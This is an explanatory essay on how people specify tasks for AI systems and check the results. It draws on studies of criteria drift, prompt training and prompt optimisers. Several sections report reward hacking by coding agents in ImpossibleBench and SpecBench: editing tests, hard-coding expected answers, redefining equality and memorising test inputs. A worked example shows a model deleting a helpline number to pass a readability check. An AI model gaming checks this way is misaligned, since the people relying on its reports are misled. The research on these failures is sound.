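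The criterion seems to have worked mainly by changing what people kept from the AI's output. In the median pitch written for originality, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% in the median pitch written for quality. People writing stories for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan think most of the added variety came from participants' own editing, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

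Pitches from the originality groups received modestly lower technical quality scores from GPT-6 Luna. Among pitches with the same score, those written to be original were still more varied, so lower quality doesn't explain the variety.

The two groups had different incentives as well as different criteria. People in the originality group competed for a limited number of bonuses, while everyone in the quality group could earn one by reaching a set standard. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding "be original" to a brief would have the same effect without money or competition.

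### Can people state their criteria in advance?

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people can't fully know what they want before they see any outputs, although writing criteria first assumes that they can. They built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes checks for them while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match the user's marks.

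Nine people who used language models in their work tried it on a simple task, picking out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The researchers call these changes criteria drift.

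One of their examples also shows that an observable criterion can fail to match what a person wants. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entry at all, while another wanted an entry for "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a check that looked for the "#" character. Two people would always agree on whether an output passed this check, but it was right only for the participant who wanted the "Nike" entry.

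The study was small, and most participants used a task and prompt that the researchers supplied. Someone who has answered the phone during three closures probably has firmer views about a water notice than these participants had about their task. Even so, the two participants who marked outputs before choosing criteria found it useful, and one who had not done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

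The two kinds of drift call for different responses. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake is learning. Relaxing "all" to "most" might mean that the original criterion was needlessly strict, or that the person has lowered the standard to what the model can do. If draft after draft gives only "in the afternoon" for when the water will be back, the employee may start to accept that, but residents still need the exact time, 13:00. To guard against this, the employee can mark the first few drafts again at the end and, if the verdicts have changed, decide whether the new standard still meets residents' needs or only makes it easier for drafts to pass.

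Newer systems automate part of this process. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *EvoRubric* (2026) describe training methods in which a language model compares responses to the same request and adds criteria for differences that the current rubric misses. EvoRubric's instructions require each new criterion to describe something observable in the text, and they allow the model to add no new criteria. *CriticGen* (2026) fits the rubric to each question and answer. People rated its rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, and a fixed rubric 3.33.

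These systems add what a model selects as important, which may not be what the user would have noticed. Comparing outputs also shows only how they differ. If every draft of the notice leaves out the date, the employee will catch the omission by checking the drafts against a criterion they wrote beforehand, but probably not by comparing the drafts with each other.

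## What if the output meets the criterion and misses the intention?

A criterion written beforehand only catches the omissions it covers. Suppose the employee adds one to the brief for the notice: a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 5 or lower. Below a heading with the date and hours, the model's draft reads:

> Your taps will not work on Tuesday. Fill a jug on Monday night. If you need water for medical equipment, telephone our emergency helpline on 01632 960147.

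This scores 5.5, which is slightly too high, if the phone number counts as one word of one syllable. The model deletes the last sentence, which lowers the score to 0.6 but leaves a resident on home dialysis with no number to call. The notice still meets every other requirement, because the brief banned all phone numbers except the helpline but didn't require the helpline number to appear.

A better version, "Need water for a medical machine? Call 01632 960147", would have brought the score down to 1.6. But both versions pass, so the criterion gives the model no reason to prefer the better one. Any check measures only some features of an output, so a change can improve the score while damaging something the check doesn't measure. A capable model that keeps revising until it passes will find more ways to pass, including bad ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system raises its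 score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

### Why no written goal covers everything

Contracts have the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economists' idea of a complete contract, which would settle what happens in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of every situation, covering more of them takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

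The paper is about reward functions, the scores used to train some AI systems, but its argument applies equally well to a brief, and it also explains why adding a measurable target can do harm. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Sometimes it is better to reward the measurable part less, or not at all. By analogy, a brief that says "aim for about grade 5, but keep anything a resident might need" may produce a better notice than one that sets a strict limit.

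The usual reply is that incomplete contracts work well enough in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this point with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. But a person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms and breaking it would have consequences. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court decide.

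Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can solve the problem by writing all these norms down. The vase hardly matters if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but matters a great deal if it is sacred. They conjecture that an AI system will have to consult norms outside its stated goal, as the person does.

Language models already do some of this. They learn from human writing, and they met many of the requirements that Yang and colleagues left out of their prompts. But a model doesn't lose wages or a reputation when it breaks something, and people can correct a problem later only if they notice it. The missing helpline number could go unnoticed until a resident needs it.

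### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks with no legitimate way to pass, to measure how often they take shortcuts. It altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written description. Some tasks had one expected answer changed, such as from 2 to 3, and others had an added test that required a different answer for the same input. The prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description. An agent that followed the description would fail, so every pass meant that the agent had violated the specification.

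GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic, multi-file tasks whose tests included one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems whose tests included one wrong answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often it had run so that it could return two different answers for the same input. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

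If the list attached to the water company's test map wrongly includes Mill Court, an agent could pass the test by adding a line of code that always returns Mill Court. The tenants there would then get a notice for every closure in town.

GPT-5 was among the newest models in this experiment and now has several successors, so these rates are out of date. Newer Claude models also took fewer shortcuts than an older one, though OpenAI's models improved less.

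### Tests that are correct but incomplete

Tests more often leave something out than contradict the description. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden one would do both in a single query. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

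gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents included Claude Code, Codex, and a third program running models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap between visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models. In one extreme case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

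The gap was also larger in bigger projects, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in describing the whole gap as reward hacking. An agent that tries to build a working database but makes mistakes where features interact would produce the same gap. The memorised table is a clear case of reward hacking, but the pass rates alone don't show how much of the rest is too. Either way, a person who relies on the visible tests gets a misleading result.

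### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first compared test results with its own reviewers' judgements on 18 tasks, using one model. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

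The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing every approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, but others broke existing code or didn't fix the reported problem.

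The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be too high for current agents. The 68% also suggests that maintainers often disagree about what to accept.

They can also accept work that doesn't do what it is supposed to. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to speed up software and that maintainers accepted. When the researchers timed the software, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked. Anyone can check for this by running a new test on the old version first.

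### Proving the wrong statement

A formal proof covers every permitted input, but it only shows that the program meets its formal specification, which may itself be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write that specification correctly. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each task, the agent read the problem in English and wrote two formal conditions for Verus, a program that verifies code written in Rust. One defined the valid inputs and the other defined the correct outputs.

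Let I be everything that the English description allows and F everything that the formal version allows. There are two ways to go wrong:

- F includes something outside I. The specification is too weak (unsound), and a verifier may approve a faulty program.
- I includes something outside F. The specification is too strong (incomplete), and a correct program may fail.

For the address function, the criterion "every address on the list has no running water" is too weak, because an empty list meets it. "The list is complete, correct and sorted by street" is too strong if the order doesn't matter.

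The researchers checked for both faults by turning each specification into a program and running it on known cases. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed on 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Three downloadable models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

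Some of the failures had little to do with understanding the problem. The downloadable models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, and every agent had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. But GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote faulty specifications for problems it could solve. The researchers could compare ordinary code for 187 of the problems it had specified incorrectly, and it had written a correct Python program for 153 of them. Contest problems come with careful descriptions, so a request like the water company's would probably leave more to misread.

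### Right answers to the wrong mathematical problem

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI system asked to prove or disprove it could correctly disprove it without contradicting the actual theorem, which covers only positive integers.

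*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, attempted 700 problems in December 2025. All were listed as open on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79% of the correct answers, solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one.

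Most of the misreadings involved terms with more than one accepted meaning. A page on the website explains which meanings the site uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that page. Attaching it might have prevented many of the misreadings.

Attaching it wouldn't have helped with problem 75. That problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every joined pair different colours. The problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite part contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia found a correct solution using a theorem from 2020. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated it there and stated it correctly in two others.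 Feng and colleagues give a corrected form of a stronger version of the problem, in which the graph must also have no more than ℵ₁ points.

People have sometimes corrected the statement of a problem before an AI system solved it. The mathematician Terence Tao notes that Erdős misformulated problem 728, and that a version in the intended spirit appeared only a few months before AI solved it. *h1* (2026), a paper about an AI prover, reports proofs of eight open problems from a collection of formal statements, including two that were proved only after someone had corrected their statements.

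A Lean file can also prove a true and relevant statement that isn't the one readers expect. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena reports that about 38 of the files don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI hadn't claimed that they did. In one case the code proves a corollary, while the paper's main result has been an open question since 1960.

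In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no general method can translate mathematical prose into Lean faithfully, because the ambiguities are too hard to resolve by computation. A person can still check whether a particular Lean statement matches the intended theorem. If it does, a Lean proof establishes the theorem even when the argument differs from the original proof's.

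### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, shortcuts almost disappeared. But the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, since they use tests to work out part of what the person wants. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored most of the benefit of seeing them, though agents could still write code that recognises test inputs.

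Showing some tests and holding back others, as *SpecBench* does, is a reasonable compromise. The hidden tests lose their value if the employee reports each failure to the agent, because the agent can then revise until it passes them too. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of shortcuts on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

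**Several partial criteria** help most when they catch different mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym*, 76.6% of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted every valid case, but only 57.8% also rejected the invalid ones. Adding more cases helped at first, but later ones mostly caught faults that earlier ones had already found. For the notice, a second readability formula would reward the same deletion as the first, while requiring the helpline number would prevent it.

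None of these experiments separately tests the effect of stating the purpose. The closest evidence is from *ImpossibleBench*, which varied the wording of its prompts. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any conflict. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on realistic tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

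Giving the agent a simple way to end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So it makes sense to tell a model what to do when a criterion conflicts with the rest of the brief. But this helps only if the model detects a conflict, and nothing in the water company's brief conflicted with deleting the number. Adding one line, "so that residents who read little English know what to do and whom to call", might have kept the number in, but that is a guess.

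The Erdős problems provide the strongest evidence for human review of the specification, because people found the misreadings that had passed a correctness check. Models are less dependable reviewers. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong.

Review gets harder as the specification grows. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and Xena estimates that understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out the many errors that would make the statement false, but it doesn't rule out an error that makes the theorem weaker and therefore easier to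 prove.

Another option is to write the statement twice. In a comment on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, a reader says they had formalised the same conjecture independently, without AI, before the post appeared. They could then confirm that the AI's proof also proved the human-written version. This guards against an AI system adding assumptions to make its job easier, a problem the reader had seen before.

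None of these sources measures how many faults people find when they review a specification in advance. Problem 75 shows that comparing the specification with the original request isn't always enough, since the original can be wrong. The author of the water company's brief could ask a colleague who answers the helpline to think of a useless notice that would still meet every criterion. That colleague is more likely than the author to notice that the brief doesn't require the phone number.

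## How well do people specify, and can they learn to do it better?

The water company's brief left out one requirement, but it was more thorough than most requests seem to be. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to check for 11 behaviours in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on its chat website, Claude.ai. Users clarified their goal before asking for help in 51.1% of conversations, gave an example of a good result in 41.1%, specified a format in 30%, and said who the output was for in 17.6%.

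A low figure isn't necessarily a bad sign. Someone who asks why their tomatoes are wilting is the audience and has no reason to mention it. Yang and colleagues also found that format is what models most often get right without being told. The figure for audience is more worrying, because a model can't easily guess that a notice is for people still learning English. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the conversations involved something meant for another reader.

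Users directed Claude more and questioned it less when it produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code:

| | Conversations with an artifact | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave an example | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
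| Checked a fact | 5.5% | 9.2% |

One explanation is that people trust work that looks finished. Another is that they check it outside the chat. If an employee prints the notice and shows it to a colleague, the chat contains no record of the check.

Anthropic also found that users who refined their work over several messages showed twice as many of the other behaviours as those who didn't (an average of 2.67, compared with 1.33), and it advises people to stay in the conversation. But longer conversations give each behaviour more chances to appear. If someone has a 10% chance of questioning the model in any one message, they will do so at least once in 19% of two-message conversations and 57% of eight-message ones, even though their skill is the same in both.

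The data cover one week and one product, and include only conversations with several exchanges. The users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model's labels agree with a person's.

### Do sophisticated prompts get better answers?

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) seems to show that the quality of the prompt matters a great deal. The researchers had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's side and Claude's side of a million conversations from November 2025. They then averaged the estimates for each side by country and by US state. The two averages correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. The researchers suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

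The years of schooling needed to understand a text measure its sophistication, not its quality. A question about tax law takes more schooling to understand than one about a birthday party, and so does its answer, however well the person asks. Sometimes a good answer should be much simpler than the prompt. For example, the company's full brief might take twelve years of schooling to understand, but the notice should take about five.

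The report's figures on success are consistent with this. Requests about software development averaged 13.8 years of schooling, and Claude judged 61% of them successful. Requests about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 years, and Claude judged 78% successful. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, probably because their users attempted harder tasks. US states showed the opposite pattern, but it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other differences.

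Averages also hide most of the variation between individuals. Suppose prompts and responses are both slightly more sophisticated in some countries than in others, but within each country the two have nothing to do with each other. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true country averages, σ the standard deviation within a country, and n the number of conversations from each country. If τ and σ are the same for prompts and responses, then:

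correlation across individual conversations = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

correlation across country averages = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With τ = 0.5 years, σ = 3 years and n = 500, the correlation is 0.03 across conversations and 0.93 across countries. Averaging 500 conversations cancels out nearly all the individual variation and leaves the small difference between countries.

The real correlation across conversations is surely well above 0.03, since hard questions tend to get hard answers. But the country figures can't show how strong it is, or how rewriting a prompt would affect the answer. A better test would give a model the same requests in plain and sophisticated wording, and have people judge the answers without seeing the prompts.

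### Do people get better with practice?

Two months later, Anthropic (2026) published *Learning curves*, which compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. When the researchers compared only people doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference fell to about 3 points. Controlling for the model, the country and the type of use as well brought it to about 4. (The report's summary says 10%, which is presumably a relative figure.)

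Claude's success ratings were based only on the conversation, so they didn't reflect what happened to the output afterwards. If the employee had thanked the model for the notice that was missing the helpline number, Claude might well have rated that as a success.

The controls adjust for what people asked about, but the comparison is still between different people, so it can't show that anyone improved. Early users may have been more technical from the start. People who get poor results are also more likely to leave, which raises the average among those who stay. If half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, the average is 65%. If four fifths of the second group then leave within six months, the average among the remaining users is 68.3%. That 3.3-point gain is about as large as the difference within tasks, and it occurs without any individual improving.

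Anthropic acknowledges both problems and presents learning as one possible explanation. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, went further in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026), saying that the analysis "shows you can develop skills" for getting more value from a model. The analysis doesn't show that, though it may be true, and people did adapt their prompts to a new image model within a 25-minute session. Following the same users from the day they signed up would be more convincing, although the models would be improving at the same time.

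### Knowing the subject

If experience does help, it could improve at least three skills that people often group together as "prompting": knowing the subject, stating requirements and judging the output. At the water company, an engineer who has never used a chatbot may know that Mill Court has two supply pipes. The employee can turn that fact into a rule. The colleague on the helpline may be the best judge of whether residents will understand the notice.

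In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025) examined which kind of experience matters most by following 36 graduate students, from computer scientists to musicians, through a data science course in which everyone could use Google's Gemini. Students with more technical experience did better in short timed exercises without AI. The researchers detected no such difference when students used AI, though with so few students they could have missed one.

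In the homework, where students had plenty of time, technical experience predicted higher grades (p = 0.041), but communication skills and experience with language models did not. Students rated themselves, and most rated their communication skills highly, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit from those skills.

The students' prompts suggest one reason. Students with more technical experience wrote clearer prompts and asked the model to improve their plans, for instance with better charts. Novices more often used it to fix errors as they came up. It is hard to ask a model to deal with outliers (extreme values that can distort an analysis) if you don't know that data can contain them.

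A larger, randomised experiment seems to contradict this. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 university students spent three days teaching themselves how language models work, using either the free version of ChatGPT or anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam. Students' "AI interaction competence" (the ability to get useful output from a model, filter it and verify it) predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

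The conflict is smaller than it looks because the exam tested what students had learned, while the homework tested what they could produce with a model's help. Students in the larger experiment also rated their own competence in a survey beforehand. Since the subject was language models, a high rating may partly reflect interest in them. The rating combines stating requirements with judging output, so we can't tell from it which one helped.

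Anand and Idan recommend short training in this skill, but none of their groups received any. Some novices got extra time, some could study together, and some got a map of the essential topics with a suggested order. The map made results less uneven. It may have worked by supplying a little subject knowledge, since a beginner can use a list of topics to work out what to ask about. The water company could similarly give employees a list of unusual closures to consider before they write a brief.

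### Training people to state requirements

The best-known early study of novices is by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023). *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites it as showing that people without AI expertise who prompt opportunistically are largely inefficient. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) draws more specific lessons from it. Novices revised their prompts haphazardly, without knowing what needed to change, and tested them on too few cases. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could also react strongly to changes in wording that people didn't expect to matter. This sensitivity to wording is largely a problem with older models, but someone who tests a prompt on one ordinary case can still miss problems that appear in unusual ones.

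Ma and colleagues then tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned novices to two groups, with 15 people in each after excluding two who had disengaged. Before and after the training, everyone tried out or read examples of a small game and a specialised chatbot, then wrote prompts to reproduce them. The score averaged the percentage of the original's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the original's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

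The control group watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT. The other group spent the session on requirements alone, without writing any full prompts. A tutoring chatbot hinted at what they had missed or got wrong, and sometimes showed them what a vague requirement allowed. For example, if someone wrote that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, the tutor could show a version in which the pieces moved upwards.

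The group trained on requirements improved by 19.1 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group improved by 0.7 points. Trained participants left out fewer requirements (3.2 on average, down from 5.6) but stated slightly more of them wrongly (0.7, up from 0.5). When both groups could revise a prompt after seeing its output, eight of the 15 trained participants made meaningful changes to its requirements, compared with two in the control group. The rest of the control group changed only the wording or nothing at all.

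The gain in stating requirements was 25.4 points, twice the 12.7-point gain in the output. A model produces some features without being told and fails at others even when told, so better requirements only partly carry over to the output. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model at the time, the trained group's overall gain rose to 23 points and the control group's to 2. An automatic prompt improver didn't make up for the lack of training either, raising the control group's gain only to 7.3 points.

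This is good evidence that people can learn to state requirements in under an hour, but the groups were small, the test closely resembled the training exercises, and the researchers gave it straight after the training. The trained group also got feedback that the control group didn't, so it's unclear whether the focus on requirements or the feedback made the difference. Even after training, the average score was 41% and the best was 63%.

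The test also left out much of the difficulty of real work. Each game already existed, so participants only had to notice its features and write them down. By contrast, nobody had decided in advance what the water notice should say, and people often discover their criteria only after seeing some outputs.

### Do professionals need the training too?

*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor on 15 professional software developers who averaged almost ten years' experience. The tutor scores a prompt on eight qualities and asks questions about the weak ones, such as what a function should do if its input is empty. After the developers had used it for an hour, the average score for their prompts rose from 63 to 72 out of 100.

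The developers already wrote clearly, scoring 80 for clarity both before and after training. Their lowest scores before training were for constraints (51) and for errors and edge cases (53), and they improved most on those two. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in published prompts, where people often left out the rules for special cases.

The improvement is weaker evidence, because the study had no control group and the tasks after training were different from those before. GPT-4.1 powered the tutor and scored the prompts, so the developers may have learned what that model rates highly. The scores covered only the prompts, not the code generated from them. Some tasks were very bare, such as writing a function that gives the difference between two dates in years. On a task like that, a developer could raise the score by adding a needless memory limit, even though such constraints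 can make a model's output worse.

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access and about ten minutes of training. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone (p = 0.027), about a third of a letter grade. Access without training didn't improve results.

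But the training may not have made anyone better at specifying. It raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, and Chen and Bao estimate that most of the benefit came from this wider use, though their confidence intervals are wide. If wider use explained the whole 0.27-point gain in grades, the extra 15% of students would each have had to gain 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or about two letter grades. That seems too much for an optional tool and ten minutes of instruction. Either the training also helped other students or the true effect is smaller than 0.27.

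### Learning to judge the output

Judging output seems harder to teach than stating requirements. Students in Ma, Koedinger and Wu's course watched a 90-minute demonstration of using AI for data cleaning between the first exercise and the homework. Their prompts improved afterwards, but the researchers think skills such as evaluating results probably need guided practice with feedback. Every student saw the demonstration, and the homework allowed more time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the teaching.

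Younger students may benefit from a short course. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop improved how middle-school pupils managed their use of a language model in science problems. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

The three skills also depend on one another. Many participants in the requirements experiment, especially those who didn't know the game Connect4, never tried playing it to a draw, so they never saw the message that appears when nobody wins and left it out of their prompts. Knowing the game or testing it more thoroughly would have helped them, whereas better writing wouldn't have.

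The water company could give its employees inexpensive practice in judging notices. It could hand them ten notices, some containing a mistake such as a missing helpline number or the wrong date, and tell them afterwards what they had missed. A second set of ten would show whether they were catching more mistakes or only rejecting more notices.

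## Which parts of specifying can models take over?

Instead of teaching employees to write better briefs, the water company could have a model write them. But specifying involves several kinds of work, and models are much better at some than at others:

| Part of the work | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Households get caught without water. |
| Finding the requirements | Some buildings have a second supply pipe. |
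| Wording them | "Leave out any address that still has an open supply pipe." |
| Writing checks | A test map that includes Mill Court |
| Deciding what counts as good | Missing a home is worse than sending a needless notice. |

### Rewording a prompt until it scores well

Models are already good at the wording. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes a prompt, scores the outputs, revises the prompt and tries again. The programs that Yang and colleagues built to drop or merge requirements work this way, and so does GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe. It repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

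1. Pick an existing prompt and run it on a few example tasks.
2. Collect a score for each output and some written feedback, such as an error message or the rubric items that the output failed.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt went wrong and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of tasks.

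In the first step, GEPA picks a prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one task, favouring those that lead on many. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, as that method tends to get stuck on one idea.

Questions in the HotpotQA benchmark require facts from more than one document. The original prompt for the second search was little more than an instruction to use the question and a summary of the first document to write a query. GEPA's version includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed, with the example of a document about a small parish when the question asks for the population of the whole region. With GPT-4.1 mini, the HotpotQA score rose from 38 to 69.

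These are the averages across six benchmarks:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 24,000 runs | Not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

GEPA needed about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average, though reinforcement learning still did better on competition maths. GPT-4.1 mini improved by 31 points on HotpotQA but only 5 on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B are now old, but the prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so they weren't tuned only to one model's quirks. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), which cites GEPA, studies the basic steps of optimising the context a model receives in this way.

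### Where does the score come from?

GEPA looks for the prompt π that gives the highest average score:

π* = arg max average of μ(Φ(x; π), m)

Here x is a task, Φ(x; π) is the output the prompt π produces, and m is what a checker needs, such as the right answer, a rubric or tests. The metric μ turns these into a score from 0 to 1. The optimiser finds π, but somebody has to supply the tasks, the answers and the metric.

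Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the metric reversed, to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The prompt still had to contain everything needed to solve the problems. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The winning prompt added remarks about honey and the Nile, and the model then usually ended with a literal placeholder instead of an answer. The same program can improve or ruin a prompt, depending on the metric it optimizes.

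The company could use GEPA to improve its prompt for notices. It would need perhaps twenty past closures, the facts for each, and a metric. If the metric rewards only a low reading grade and correct hours, GEPA could select a prompt that leaves the helpline number out of every future notice.

A model could write the metric too. But the experiments with rubrics showed that model-written criteria often fail to improve the work by an expert's standards. Somebody also still has to decide whether the metric is right.

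### Finding requirements before coding

*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) applies a similar loop to the requirements for a change to existing software. Its agents follow the connections between parts of the code to collect relevant information, then fill in a form with nine main headings. They generate both code and tests from the completed form. If the code fails any test, they classify the fault in the requirements as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and revise the requirements.

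Tian tested WiseSpec on 100 tasks from each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. The closest competitor was Claude Code running the same models:

| | Solved by Claude Code | Solved by WiseSpec | Claude Code's change fits the code | WiseSpec's change fits the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Lite | 36% | 39% | 72% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Verified | 46% | 51% | 77% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Pro | 24% | 35% | 84% | 100% |
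| Qwen-Plus, Lite | 26% | 28% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus, Verified | 33% | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Qwen-Plus, Pro | 20% | 26% | 77% | 99% |

The paper's headline average improvement of 13.17% includes comparisons with two weaker competitors. Against Claude Code alone, the average gain is about 5 percentage points.

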